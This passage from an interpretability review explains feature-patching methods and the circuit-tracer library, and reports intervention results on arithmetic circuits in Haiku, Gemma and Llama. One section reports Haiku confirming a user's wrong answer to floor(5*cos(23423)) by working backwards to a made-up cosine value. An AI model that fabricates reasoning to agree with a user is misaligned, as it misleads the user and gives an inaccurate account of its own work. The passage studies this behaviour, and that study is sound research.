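y*(ℓ) = y(ℓ) + Δ(ℓ)

During the new run, the researcher replaces the output of every MLP in the range with y*(ℓ), regardless of what the MLP would have computed from its altered input. The last row of the double-counting table covers this case. The researcher changes nothing after the range, so each later MLP computes its output from the altered residual stream.

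Suppose the source feature is in layer 1 and the range is layers 1 to 5. The intervention changes the residual stream that reaches layer 3, so a feature that reads from it there can have a new activation. But the MLP outputs in layers 3 to 5 are fixed, so the change in that feature has no effect within the range. Knock-on effects can only begin at layer 6, where the underlying model's own MLPs respond to the altered stream. If the answer changes as the graph implies, some of that change may therefore come from the underlying model rather than the transcoder.

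The range has to end before the model's last layer, because otherwise no MLP could respond and the intervention would not test any claim about how the model reacts. Since the range ends early, constrained patching does not capture the whole effect of a CLT feature. For example, a layer-1 feature may also write to layers 6, 7 and 8. With a range of 1 to 5, the researcher does not change those contributions directly, and they fall only if the MLPs in those layers react to the earlier change.

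### Iterative patching and direct effects

Iterative patching lets features within the range respond to the intervention. The researcher changes a feature in layer 1 and decodes the result into new MLP outputs. The researcher then runs the layer 2 encoder on the altered residual stream and decodes the new feature activations. This repeats through the end of the range, and the resulting residual stream is passed back into the underlying model.

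This includes the knock-on effects that constrained patching blocks, but within the range the transcoder computes those effects instead of Haiku. Suppose we want to test whether Haiku passes a change from _6 + _9 on to "sum = _5". If both features are within the range, the transcoder computes the fall in "sum = _5" from its own weights, so the fall is not evidence about Haiku. Constrained patching is better for testing the graph because it blocks knock-on effects within the range and lets Haiku's MLPs compute the later ones.

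Iterative patching also lets errors cascade. Each decoding step is slightly inaccurate, and the next encoder takes the result as input. The thresholds can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1 and should have a pre-activation of 0.9, which would leave its activation at zero. An error of 0.2 raises the pre-activation to 1.1, and the feature's activation jumps from 0 to 1.1. It then writes to its own layer and possibly many later ones, and features there respond to a signal that the underlying model would never have produced.

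Direct-effects patching blocks every knock-on effect of an intervention. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used it on Qwen-3, a family of open language models. They gave the models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" if the model is going to say "accountant". They found features for the planned word and changed them, both with the rest of the model free to respond (full interventions) and with its other features frozen (direct-effects interventions).

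The direct effects were much weaker. Removing the planned-word features did less harm, and multiplying them by five lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that much of the influence passes through intermediate features that promote "a" or "an". The same comparison could be made for addition, where _6 + _9 has direct arrows to answers ending in 5 as well as a route through "sum = _5". The gap between a full and a direct-effects intervention on _6 + _9 would roughly indicate how much the indirect routes matter.

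### Where the range should end

A range that ends too early leaves out much of what the chosen features write. A range that ends too late covers the layers where later features should respond, so the response disappears. Ameisen and colleagues use the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which 18L completes with "DAG", to show how to look for a good end layer.

In the graph for this prompt, features for the word "Analytics" affect the answer mostly through three intermediate groups, labelled "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", all in layer 13 or later. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each "Analytics" feature with a large steering factor over ranges of layers that started at layer 1 and ended at different layers. From the graph, they expected the effect on the score for "DAG" to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the end layer approached the last layer of the model.

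The expected decline comes from the patching method. If the range ends at layer 12, all the intermediate groups can still respond to the intervention. If it ends at layer 15, the MLP outputs in layers 13 to 15 are fixed, so groups in those layers can't respond. If it extends to the last layer, the intervention can affect the answer only through the direct arrows from "Analytics". The sweep therefore tests the graph as well as helping to choose a setting. An effect that kept growing well past layer 13 would suggest that the intermediate groups matter less than the graph implies.

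In the addition circuit, one chain runs from "ends in 6" through _6 + _9 to "sum = _5". The intervention range should end before the layer where _6 + _9 reads its input, so that Haiku's own MLP can respond there. If the range also covers the layers _6 + _9 writes to, "sum = _5" can change only through more direct arrows, and the intervention doesn't test the chain. Supernodes make the end layer harder to choose because their features may be in different layers, and an end layer that suits one feature can be too late for another.

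For each supernode in their acronym experiments, Ameisen and colleagues chose the end layer that suppressed the answer most. They acknowledge that this makes the validation coarse, since the graph should in principle predict the effect of changing any feature at any layer. This choice also makes supernodes hard to compare, because when two have different end layers, a larger effect from one may reflect its end layer rather than its importance.

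The test would be more convincing if the experimenter chose the end layer from the graph before intervening, or reported the effect at every end layer. In one broader experiment, Ameisen and colleagues fixed the range in advance as each feature's own layer and the next two. They call this choice arbitrary, but the results could not have influenced it.

### How strongly to steer

Removing a feature (M = 0) often has little effect on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues frequently had to use negative factors to change the output noticeably, usually −1 for supernodes. When they injected features that were inactive on the prompt, they often set the activations well above their normal levels. They describe these choices as somewhat ad hoc.

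They suspect that strong steering is necessary because an intervention captures only part of the mechanism, even when the graph is right about a feature's role. Some of the same information may be in the error nodes or in features left out of the supernode, and some may enter the residual stream after the patched range.

Suppose the underlying model has 10 units of a signal for "ends in 6". Steering leaves 10 + (M − 1) × 6 units if the chosen supernode carries 6 of them, and 10 + (M − 1) × 2 units if it carries only 2.

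| M | Signal left if the supernode carries 6 of 10 units | Signal left if it carries 2 of 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| −1 | −2 | 6 |
| −5 | −26 | −2 |

The right steering factor depends on how much of the signal the supernode carries. A factor of −1 is enough to cancel the signal when the supernode carries most of it, but not when it carries a fifth. A factor of −5 is enough for the weaker supernode, but on the stronger one it reverses the signal and more than doubles its size.

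In the acronym example, the "say _A" supernode needed a factor of −5 for a visible effect. It contains only one feature, while "say D_" contains six. It also influences the answer mostly indirectly, through "say DA_".

A result at −5 is weaker evidence than the same result at 0 or −1. Features are never negative in normal use, so any factor below 0 creates an input that the underlying model would not get from this feature on real text. The change at −5 is also three times as large as at −1, and an MLP may respond to a change of that size in ways unrelated to the feature's usual role. An effect at −5 shows that the feature's decoder vectors can influence the answer when the change is large enough, but it is less clear that the feature influences the answer at its normal strength.

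If a weak intervention at −1 failed because the supernode was incomplete, adding other features with the same role should produce the effect at −1. The researcher can also report the effect at several factors, such as 0, −1, −2 and −5. An effect that grows steadily in the predicted direction is better evidence than one that appears suddenly at −5.

Hanna and Ameisen's Qwen-3 experiments illustrate why strengthening a feature can be a better test than suppressing it. Removing random active features sometimes made the models worse at choosing between "a" and "an", so removing any feature could be expected to do some harm. Multiplying the planned-word features by five greatly improved the models' performance on sentences that needed "an", while multiplying random features by five did not make them better at choosing the article. Performance on sentences that needed "a" hardly changed under either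 intervention, perhaps because "a" is the more common article and the models choose it by default.

### Frozen and free attention

Ameisen and colleagues freeze attention during their interventions, so the "=" position keeps the same attention weights on 36 and 59 even if the information at those positions changes. The frozen attention layers still carry the changed information forward, but they cannot redirect it.

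If attention patterns are free to change during the intervention, a test could give a misleading result even if every arrow in the graph was correct. Suppose that suppressing "ends in 6" on the token 36 caused the "=" position to attend less to that token. The "=" position would then also receive less information about the size of 36, and activity on the magnitude paths would fall. A researcher might conclude that the ones-digit path feeds the magnitude paths, when the intervention had reduced the information reaching both.

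Freezing attention can also hide a real effect. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model what year the Second World War ended and gave it three options, with 1945 as option B. They found three features that seem to mark the correct option. When they activated these features on option C, the model answered C. But the model makes this choice through attention, so freezing the attention patterns keeps the answer from changing. Someone who tested the three features only with frozen attention could easily have concluded that they had no role in the choice.

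Addition probably depends less on such choices, since the model needs both operands whatever they are. Each intervention is still worth running twice, once with attention frozen and once with it free. The frozen run tests whether the features influence one another as the graph implies, given where the model attended. The free run is closer to what Haiku would do if the feature had a different value. If the two runs give different answers, the difference comes from changes in attention, which the graph does not represent.

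### The circuit-tracer library

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot run these steps on Haiku because its weights are not public. They can run them on open models with *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a free software library that finds attribution graphs, displays them and carries out interventions.

The library loads a model together with its transcoders. One command does the clean run and returns the output scores and feature activations. Each intervention is a list of four numbers: layer, token position, feature and new activation. For example, (8, 3, 3829, 5.0) sets feature 3829 in layer 8 to 5.0 at position 3. The last number is an activation, not a steering factor, so a researcher who wants a steering factor of M = −1 for a feature with activation 5.0 has to enter −5.0. Running the intervention returns the new output scores and transcoder feature activations.

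By default, circuit-tracer uses iterative patching, but users can select constrained patching or direct-effects patching instead. The default setting is easy to overlook, and two people could report different results for the same features and steering factor because only one of them kept it.

Hanna and colleagues used constrained patching to repeat the Texas-to-California swap in Gemma-2 2B. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 at the position of "Dallas" and set the California features to 10 times their original value, presumably taken from a second prompt, about Oakland, where they had identified those features. They patched layers 16 to 21, a range late enough for all the chosen features to have an effect. The intervention reduced the probability of "Austin" from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" then had a probability of 30.3%. The swap worked but required strong steering, since multiplying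 the Texas features by −4 changes them five times as much as removing them would.

The library can also keep an intervention going while the model writes several tokens. In another example, Hanna and colleagues held the "Spanish" features at −2 times their original value, and the model continued a Spanish sentence in English. Tests of addition may need this option because some language models split numbers into single digits. Such a model would write the 9 of 95 first, so an intervention on the last digit would only affect the next token.

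The choice of models has grown since the 2025 paper. The documentation for version 0.5.0, on PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page (PyPI is the public index of Python packages), lists the following:

| Model | Available transcoders |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2 (2B) | Per-layer, and CLTs with 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
| Llama-3.2 (1B) | Per-layer and CLT |
| Qwen-3 (0.6B to 14B) | Per-layer |
| Gemma-3 (270M to 27B) | Per-layer |
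| GPT-OSS (20B) | CLT |

The library has added support for Gemma-3 and GPT-OSS. It relies on other software to read and change a model's internal values, and the default, TransformerLens, does not support every model. Gemma-3 needs NNSight instead, which is slower, uses more memory and may lack some functions. People can also steer Gemma-2 2B's features on the website Neuronpedia without writing code.

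Circuit-tracer also added support for Top-K transcoders in 2026 (Neuronpedia, 2026). These keep a limited number of the highest-scoring features active and set the rest to zero. This makes interventions harder to interpret, because a later feature may be set to zero when other features start to score higher, even if its own score has not changed.

If a model has no published transcoders, researchers have to train them before studying it. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that trains a CLT and passes it to circuit-tracer for graphs and interventions. Training a CLT for Llama-3.2 1B, with 65,536 features in each of the model's 16 layers, took 17 hours on eight H100s. The interface also lets users group features into clusters and intervene on a whole cluster at once, much as Ameisen and colleagues do with supernodes.

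## What happened when addition features were suppressed, swapped or injected

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph for 36+59 by setting each supernode in Haiku, one at a time, to −1 times its original value, then measuring all the later supernodes and Haiku's answer. They describe the results as largely consistent with the graph. That seems fair for the features and the tens digit of the answer, but the last digit is harder to explain.

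### Operand features

Reversing the "ends in 6" feature on the token 36 suppressed the whole ones-digit path: _6 + _9, "sum = _5" and the feature for totals ending in 95. The magnitude features, including "near 92", stayed mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98. Reversing "ends in 9" on the token 59 also suppressed the ones-digit path but not the magnitude path, and this time Haiku answered 91.

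Reversing the rough-size features "near 30" on the token 36 or "near 59" on the token 59 reduced the activity of the low-precision lookup-table features, the magnitude sum feature and the sum features that depend on it. The ones-digit path did not change.

These results are more convincing together than separately. If Ameisen and colleagues had tested only the ones-digit path, the magnitude path might have survived just because it is hard to disturb. The magnitude tests show that it can be disturbed while the ones-digit path survives. Psychologists who study brain damage look for the same pattern, called a double dissociation, in which each of two patients has lost an ability that the other keeps.

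Some of this agreement comes from the method, though. The fall in _6 + _9 was a direct effect and so nearly guaranteed. Some of the features that stayed intact were also nearly certain to do so. If the graph has no direct arrow from "ends in 6" to a magnitude feature, and that feature takes its input inside the patched range of layers, its activation cannot change, no matter how Haiku's own MLPs would have responded.

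"Near 92" and the answer are better evidence because they come later. By that point, Haiku's MLPs could have passed the disturbance on to the magnitude estimate, but they mostly didn't, and both wrong answers were still in the nineties.

The graph therefore predicted which features would weaken and which would stay active. It also predicted that the answer would be in the nineties and no longer end in 5, but not that it would be 98 or 91 specifically.

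### Features closer to the answer

Ameisen and colleagues also reversed features at the "=" sign, where the paths come together. Reversing _6 + _9 spread Haiku's answer over a range of 5, so the output was still about the right size but no longer concentrated on one number. This fits the graph, in which _6 + _9 supplies the last digit and the magnitude paths supply the rest, though the graph did not show how wide the spread would be.

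A spread of 5 is half the range of ten that the circuit can tolerate, which suggests that what remained after the intervention was more precise than it needed to be.

Reversing the feature for totals ending in 95 spread the answer over a wider band. After seeing this result, Ameisen and colleagues suggested that the band may come from "near 92", which would still be active. From the graph, however, one could have expected 85 and 105 to do better than 93 and 94. Both _6 + _9 and "sum = _5" come earlier in the chain, so reversing a later feature should not affect them, and _6 + _9 has its own arrows to answers ending in 5. If the band does come from "near 92", those direct arrows must be weak compared with the magnitude estimate.

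### Why 98 and 91

With the 6 suppressed, Haiku answered 98. Ameisen and colleagues point out that 9 + 9 also ends in 8, so Haiku might have used the remaining 9 twice. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have made Haiku add 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91. They warn that "such numerology must be taken with a grain of salt".

The warning is sound, because this kind of explanation is easy to find. Whatever the last digit of the wrong answer, exactly one digit gives it when added to 9. For 98 that digit is 9, and for 90 it would have been 1. The only surprising thing about 98 is that the missing digit matches the remaining one. If each wrong answer ended in a random digit other than 5, the chance of at least one such match in two tries would be 1 − (8/9)², or about 21%.

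Other rules would have sounded just as reasonable. If Haiku had treated the suppressed digit as 0, the answers would have been 99 and 96. If it had subtracted the digit instead of adding it, they would have ended in 3 and 7. With several rules to choose from, the chance that one fits either answer is well above 21%.

The simplified graph doesn't explain why reversing "ends in 6" made Haiku assign a high probability to one wrong number, while reversing _6 + _9 made it spread the probability across several numbers. In the graph, "ends in 6" affects the last digit through _6 + _9, so the two interventions should have had similar effects.

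One possible explanation is that reversing "ends in 6" activated a lookup-table feature that is normally inactive on this prompt. The intervention changes the information about 36 before it reaches any lookup-table feature, so a different one could activate. Reversing _6 + _9 happens after that point and could not have this effect. An attribution graph includes only features that are active on the prompt, so it could not have shown the replacement. Lindsey and colleagues describe this omission of inactive features as a general shortcoming of the method.

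Repeating the two interventions would test this explanation. If a single lookup-table feature took over and still used the remaining digit, it must have been _9 + _9 when the answer was 98 and _6 + _5 when the answer was 91, since no other pairs that include the remaining digit give those last digits. If those features stay at zero, the wrong digits came from somewhere else, perhaps from the unnatural state that a reversed feature creates.

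### Suppression in a journal citation

Lindsey and colleagues ran a more demanding test on the citation to volume 36 of *Polymer*. The prompt ends with "Polymer, 36, 837, 1", so Haiku has to supply the last three digits of the year.

The graph for this prompt has five features also seen in simple sums: "add something near 36", "add _6", _6 + _9, "near 36 plus near 60" and the feature for totals ending in 95. The second number, 1959, does not appear in the text, and two groups of features about the journal take its place. One group responds to journals founded around 1960 and the other to journals founded in years ending in 0.

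Lindsey and colleagues ran two interventions. In one, they set _6 + _9 to −2 times its value. In the other, they set it to −1 times its value and injected _9 + _9 at a strength of +1, which presumably means its normal activation on a prompt where it is active. The table shows the probabilities they give for the six most likely completions in each case. A dash means the number was not among the six.

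| Last three digits of the year | No intervention | _6 + _9 at −2 | _6 + _9 at −1, _9 + _9 at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 992 | – | 2.3% | – |
| 993 | 0.1% | 22.2% | 2.2% |
| 994 | 0.4% | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 995 | 98.6% | – | 18.2% |
| 996 | 0.1% | – | 0.7% |
| 997 | 0.1% | 54.8% | 7.2% |
| 998 | 0.1% | 8.5% | 66.6% |
| 999 | – | 1.8% | – |

Suppression alone lowered the probability of 995 from near certainty to less than 2%. The six most likely answers were all still in the 1990s, and about 81% of the probability went to numbers within two of 995. This looks much like the spread over a range of 5 in the 36+59 test.

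The table also shows that the probability is spread unevenly. Although 994 and 996 are closest to 995, they received much less probability than 993 and 997. Odd numbers received about 79% of the probability, and even numbers in the top six about 15%. Perhaps some information that the total should be odd remained in Haiku, since some of its addition features depend on the remainder after division by 2 and would not need _6 + _9. One prompt is not enough to be sure, but the pattern illustrates why the result of suppressing a feature is hard to predict.

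Before the intervention, Haiku's second choice was 994, and 997 had a probability of only 0.1%, so Haiku did not simply fall back on its next most likely answer. A steering factor of −2 changes the MLP outputs three times as much as removing the feature would, so it probably pushed Haiku towards some answers as well as away from 995.

### Direct and indirect effects in the citation

Suppressing _6 + _9 had only a weak direct effect on the year. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the change in Haiku's answer to the indirect effect, which runs through the sum feature and the features that promote particular outputs.

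The activations support this. Of the five other groups in the diagram, two fell to 0% activation, evidently the feature for totals ending in 95 and the one that promotes "995". The other three stayed at 100%. These were "near 36 plus near 60", a group that promotes recent years and one that promotes numbers starting with 99.

This result is better evidence for a chain of steps than most of the results on 36+59. The fall in the sum feature was expected, since _6 + _9 feeds it directly. But if _6 + _9 affected the output only through its direct arrows, Haiku would probably still have answered 1995. Because it lost that answer, its output must have depended on the change in the intermediate features, as hypothesized in the graph.

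The tens digit is weaker evidence here than in 36+59 that Haiku estimated the size of the sum. The groups that promote recent years and numbers starting with 99 would both make the 1990s more likely, with or without such an estimate. In a bare addition problem, features outside the magnitude paths contribute less to the tens digit.

### Why the swap tests more

When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the _6 + _9 feature with the _9 + _9 feature, the probability of 998 rose from 0.1% to 66.6%, as expected from the injected feature's label, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. Haiku gave the answer that would be correct for volume 39, since 1959 + 39 = 1998.

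In the suppression test, with _6 + _9 suppressed and nothing injected, Haiku gave 998 a probability of 8.5% and 997 a higher one. When _9 + _9 was also injected, 998 rose to 66.6% and 997 fell to 7.2%. The two tests used different strengths, so comparing them does not fully isolate the effect of the injection. But milder suppression alone seems unlikely to have favoured 998 so strongly.

The swap also tests what later layers do with the _9 + _9 feature, which neither suppression nor an operand plot can show. The citation did not meet the feature's condition, and the feature would have been inactive without the intervention. Haiku's later layers still used it to produce 8. Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groupings before measuring any interventions, so they could not have changed the label to fit the answer.

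Steering strengths of −1 and +1 were enough here, whereas Hanna and colleagues needed much stronger steering for the Texas-to-California swap in Gemma. Haiku still gave 995 a probability of 18.2%, which suggests that some of the original signal remained. Other features may also carry it.

The swap cannot rule out the method taught in school, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1 into the tens column. Injecting _1 + _2, which produces no carry, could distinguish the two methods. This test would work better on 36 + 59 than on the citation, where the preference for numbers starting with 99 could produce 1993 whichever method Haiku used.

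Lindsey and colleagues report one swap of this kind. It succeeded, but a single success doesn't show how often such swaps work. There are 55 unordered pairs of final digits, and Haiku has lookup-table features for many of them. Injecting each of these features into the same prompt would show whether the predicted digit usually appears or whether _9 + _9 was an exception.

### A calculation worked backwards

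Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed features in a longer calculation. A user asks Haiku for floor(5*cos(23423)), where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number, and says they worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku can't compute this cosine directly. It writes out several steps, states that cos(23423) is about 0.8, multiplies by 5 and confirms the user's answer. The cosine is actually about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

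According to the graph, Haiku got 0.8 by working backwards. It took the 4 from the user's message, and it had already written that the next step would be to multiply by 5. A feature for "4/5 → 0.8" then supplied the number that would lead to the user's answer. Much like the _6 + _9 feature in addition, this feature combines two inputs and points to a memorised result.

To test this, they looked at the moment when Haiku has written "cos(23423) ≈ 0." and is about to choose the next digits. Without any intervention, "8" had a probability of 67%. They then set each of five groups of features to −5 times its original value. The results for three groups were as follows (going by which of the other groups fell):

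| Group suppressed | Likeliest next digit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "5" | 4 | 80% |
| "divide by 5" | 4 | 97% |
| "4" | 3 | 61% |

The other two groups were "4/5 → 0.8" and "say 8". In one of these tests, the most likely digit became 4, with a probability of 89%. In the other, it became 9, at 45%, and the probability of "8" fell to 9%.

Suppressing any group lowered the activity of later groups, as expected from the graph. In the clearest example, suppressing "5" reduced "divide by 5", "4/5 → 0.8" and "say 8" to 0%, while "4" stayed at 96%. This supports the claim that the 4 and the 5 enter the calculation separately.

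The graph predicted that Haiku would move away from 0.8, and Haiku did so every time. The graph did not predict which digit would replace the 8. The 4 makes sense in hindsight, since Haiku would be left with 4 if it started from the user's answer and no longer divided it by 5. This explanation has more support than the one about 98, because three interventions led to the same digit. But all three acted on the same short path, so they are not independent. The steering was also very strong, so some of the effects could come from the size of the change.

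A different experiment gives more exact support for the backward calculation. Lindsey and colleagues changed the answer the user claimed to have found. Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.2 when the user claimed 1, 0.4 for 2, and 0.6 for 3, which in each case is the claimed answer divided by 5. If Haiku had picked the digits at random, all three would have matched only one time in a thousand.

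The same changes were made to a prompt that replaced the cosine with √0.64, which Haiku can work out. Haiku wrote 0.8 every time, whatever answer the user suggested. So, of the two problems, Haiku works backwards from the suggested answer only on the one it cannot solve.

Lindsey and colleagues tested these features only by suppression, which shows that certain features matter but does not predict an exact digit. Changing the prompt shows what Haiku computes but not which features compute it. Swapping features could show which ones matter and also predict an exact digit. If a researcher replaced the features for the suggested answer 4 with features for 3, and left the text alone, Haiku should write 0.6.

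### A sum inside a larger problem

In all these cases, Haiku outputs the result of the lookup immediately. Lindsey and colleagues also traced a prompt where it should not, "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which Haiku correctly completes with 27.

In the graph, a "4 + 5" lookup-table feature directly promotes the answer 9, which would be wrong here, and also feeds a lookup-table feature for 3 × 9. Other features detect a sum that will be multiplied. They promote both lookup-table features, along with one that seems to mark 9 as an intermediate step. That last feature has its strongest negative effect on the output "9", so it might stop Haiku from answering with the intermediate result. But the effect is weak in the graph, and the strongest inputs against "9" come from error nodes, so Lindsey and colleagues are unsure whether this mechanism matters in Haiku itself.

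They do not report any interventions on this prompt, so the account is still a hypothesis. A swap would be especially informative here because it could show whether Haiku uses the sum or only promotes a final digit. If Haiku has a lookup-table feature for 4 + 4, injecting it in place of the 4 + 5 feature should change the answer from 27 to 24, because Haiku would multiply 8 by 3. A feature that could only promote answers ending in 8 might produce 8 or 28, but not 24. The *Polymer* swap doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because both would lead to the same year.

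### Correcting arithmetic errors in Llama

The studies of Haiku disrupt calculations that Haiku usually gets right, or in which it at least reaches the answer the user wanted. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) instead changed features to correct mistakes. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, on arithmetic problems that it solves in written steps.

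They drew an attribution graph for each step and trained a classifier to recognise wrong steps from properties of the graph, such as how many features are active and how strongly. On arithmetic, the classifier ranked a random wrong step above a random correct one about 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best other method they tried. When it flagged a step, they could look for features that might have caused the error.

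One of the problems was (7*((5+9)+7)). Llama correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied by 7 too early. It got 98, added 7 and answered 105. In the graph for the wrong step, Zhao and colleagues found a very active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. They reran the model to the point of the error and set this feature to zero. Llama now added 7 to 14, multiplied the result by 7 and gave the correct answer, 147.

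For the expression (-(5+(4*9))), Zhao and colleagues strengthened a feature instead. Llama had correctly computed the inner part as 41, but then subtracted 41 from −1 and output −42. They suspected that it had failed to treat the minus sign as multiplication by −1, so they amplified a multiplication feature just before the error. Llama then multiplied −1 by 41 to get −41. They don't state how much they amplified the feature.

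In both cases the feature had the effect that its label suggests. But neither test shows much about how Llama adds. The interventions changed which operation Llama performed, but its arithmetic was correct both before and after them (7 × 14 is 98, and −1 − 41 is −42). The removal of 87 addition features from a Llama model, mentioned earlier, is closer to a test of addition itself.

The effect on 105 may also be quite shallow. A feature in the last layer has no later MLP to influence, so it can only change the scores of the next token. The wrong step began with "Multiply" and the corrected one with "Add". Setting the feature to zero may only have made "Multiply" less likely, with the rest following from the text once Llama had written "Add 7 to the result". One could test this by leaving the feature alone and starting the step with "Add". If Llama still reached 147, the intervention would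 have done no more than change that word.

A bigger difference from the tests on Haiku is that Zhao and colleagues replaced every MLP in Llama with a per-layer transcoder and did all their analysis on this modified model. Each transcoder has 131,072 features and keeps at most 128 of them active. This makes interventions simple, because the features are part of the model and setting one to zero needs no special patching. But the results are about the modified model. Ordinary Llama may not make the same mistakes on these problems, or may make them for different reasons. Repeating the interventions with the original MLPs in place would settle this.

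Zhao and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, not a general solution. They describe two successful corrections, but two chosen examples cannot show how often the approach would work.

The table below brings the interventions together. "Expected" means what the graph or the feature's label implied before the result was known.

| Prompt and model | Features and strength | Expected | Result |
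|---|---|---|---|
| 36+59, Haiku | "Ends in 6" at −1 | Ones-digit path falls, magnitude path survives, answer in the nineties not ending in 5 | As expected; answer 98 |
| 36+59, Haiku | "Ends in 9" at −1 | The same | As expected; answer 91 |
| 36+59, Haiku | "Near 30" or "near 59" at −1 | Magnitude path falls, ones-digit path survives | As expected |
| 36+59, Haiku | _6 + _9 at −1 | Last digit becomes uncertain | Answer spread over a range of 5 |
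| 36+59, Haiku | Totals ending in 95, at −1 | 95 becomes less likely | Answer spread over a wider band |
| *Polymer* citation, Haiku | _6 + _9 at −2 | Last digit of the year changes | 1997 (54.8%) or 1993 (22.2%) |
| *Polymer* citation, Haiku | _6 + _9 at −1, _9 + _9 at +1 | 1998 | 1998 (66.6%) |
| cos(23423) with suggested answer 4, Haiku | "5", "divide by 5" or "4" at −5 | Estimate moves away from 0.8 | Next digit 4, 4 and 3 |
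| cos(23423) with suggested answer 4, Haiku | "4/5 → 0.8" or "say 8" at −5 | "8" becomes less likely | Next digit 4 in one test, 9 in the other |
| (7*((5+9)+7)), Llama with transcoders as MLPs | Multiplication feature set to 0 | Llama adds before it multiplies | 147 instead of 105 |
| (-(5+(4*9))), Llama with transcoders as MLPs | Multiplication feature amplified, strength not stated | Llama multiplies by −1 | −41 instead of −42 |

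## Checking the circuit with neurons and subspaces

Interventions on features rely on a transcoder for the features to change, the directions in which to change the MLP outputs, and the readings of later features. If the features divide up the computation in a way that the model does not, the same error affects all three. Neurons avoid this problem because they are parts of the model itself. A subspace (a small set of directions in the residual stream) also avoids it if a researcher finds those directions by experimenting on the model's own activations.

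Such a test needs a model whose weights are public. Llama 3.1 8B is suitable because it has published transcoders and its tokenizer encodes every whole number up to 999 as one token, so a researcher can run the same grid of addition problems used for Haiku. On each problem, the researcher records feature and neuron activations at the "=" sign, then selects the important neurons by a rule that doesn't use the transcoder. The researcher can then compare the operand plots of the features and the selected neurons, and the errors caused by removing each group.

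### Finding 28 addition neurons

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, looked for the point in Llama where the sum first appears. Suppose Llama is working on 20+30, and a researcher replaces part of its residual stream at the last token with the same part from a run on 36+59. If that part holds the sum, Llama should answer 95. Their method, distributed alignment search, adjusts a set of directions R until swaps like this succeed as often as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. If h_o is the original vector and h_c is the one from the other run, the new vector is

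h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

Everything outside the subspace keeps its original value. For addition, Feucht and colleagues used 16 directions out of 4,096. The success rate for swapping the sum reached 100% after the MLP in layer 18.

The search favours any directions that make the swap work, so success alone doesn't show that Llama normally uses them. Feucht and colleagues went on to ask which neurons in layer 18 write into the subspace. Each neuron adds a multiple of a fixed output vector d to the residual stream. Its write score is the share of that vector's length that lies inside the subspace:

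ω = ‖Rᵀd‖ / ‖d‖

A score of 1 means that the neuron writes only into the subspace, and 0 means that it writes nothing there. A random vector would score about √(16/4,096), or 0.06. Feucht and colleagues set a cutoff of 0.4, which they chose by eye from the distribution of scores. Only 28 neurons exceeded it, about 0.2% of the layer. They then measured accuracy on problems with both operands from 1 to 100:

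| Change to the layer 18 MLP | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.60% |
| The 28 neurons set to zero | 24.11% |
| All the other neurons set to zero | 86.36% |
| Signs of the 28 neurons reversed | 2.97% |

Removing the 28 neurons did far more harm than removing the thousands of others, so the fall to 24% cannot be damage that any large disturbance to the layer would cause. The cutoff of 0.4 was probably a little too strict. With only the 28 neurons left, most of the errors were on problems with two large operands, which suggests that some neurons that track larger numbers fell below the cutoff.

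The neurons' activity rises and falls as the sum increases, repeating every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps. A wave that repeats every T steps can be drawn as a circle on which a number n has the coordinates cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T). On the circle with period 10, the numbers 5, 85 and 95 are at the same point, so this circle gives the last digit. The circle with period 100 separates 85 from 95, but 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. Neurons with the same period write to the same plane of the residual stream, and their combined output points to the sum's position on that circle.

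Two of the 28 neurons have period 2 and track whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues set only these two to zero, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. Similar parity neurons in Haiku could explain why it still favoured odd years in the *Polymer* citation after the suppression of _6 + _9, though this is a guess based on results from a different model.

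Llama uses the same neurons to answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?" It appears to turn August into 8, add 6 to get 14, and turn 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying the contents of the subspace from a question about months into an unrelated addition problem. If the contents came from the August question, Llama should answer the addition problem with 14. In over 60% of swaps, it gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100 (here 114), and the swap never made a month more likely. This test is as demanding as a swap between lookup-table features because it requires predicting a specific number, and it needs no transcoder.

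Writing a chosen sum onto the circles was harder than copying one from another prompt. Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size to get a clear effect. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account of the same work, calls the team's story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

### Addition features that match neurons

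In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the same 28 neurons inside three transcoders for layer 18, one of their own and two from Llama Scope, a published collection. They applied the write score and the cutoff of 0.4 to the transcoders' decoder vectors.

| Transcoder | Total features | Features above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Their own (Top-K, 64 active at a time) | 262,144 | 50 |
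| Llama Scope, narrow (JumpReLU) | 32,768 | 48 |
| Llama Scope, wide (JumpReLU) | 131,072 | 87 |

The number of addition features barely depends on the size of the transcoder. Two of the counts are close to 56, which is what one would expect if every neuron had one feature for its positive activity and another for its negative activity. (Neurons in Llama can take either sign, but features cannot be negative.)

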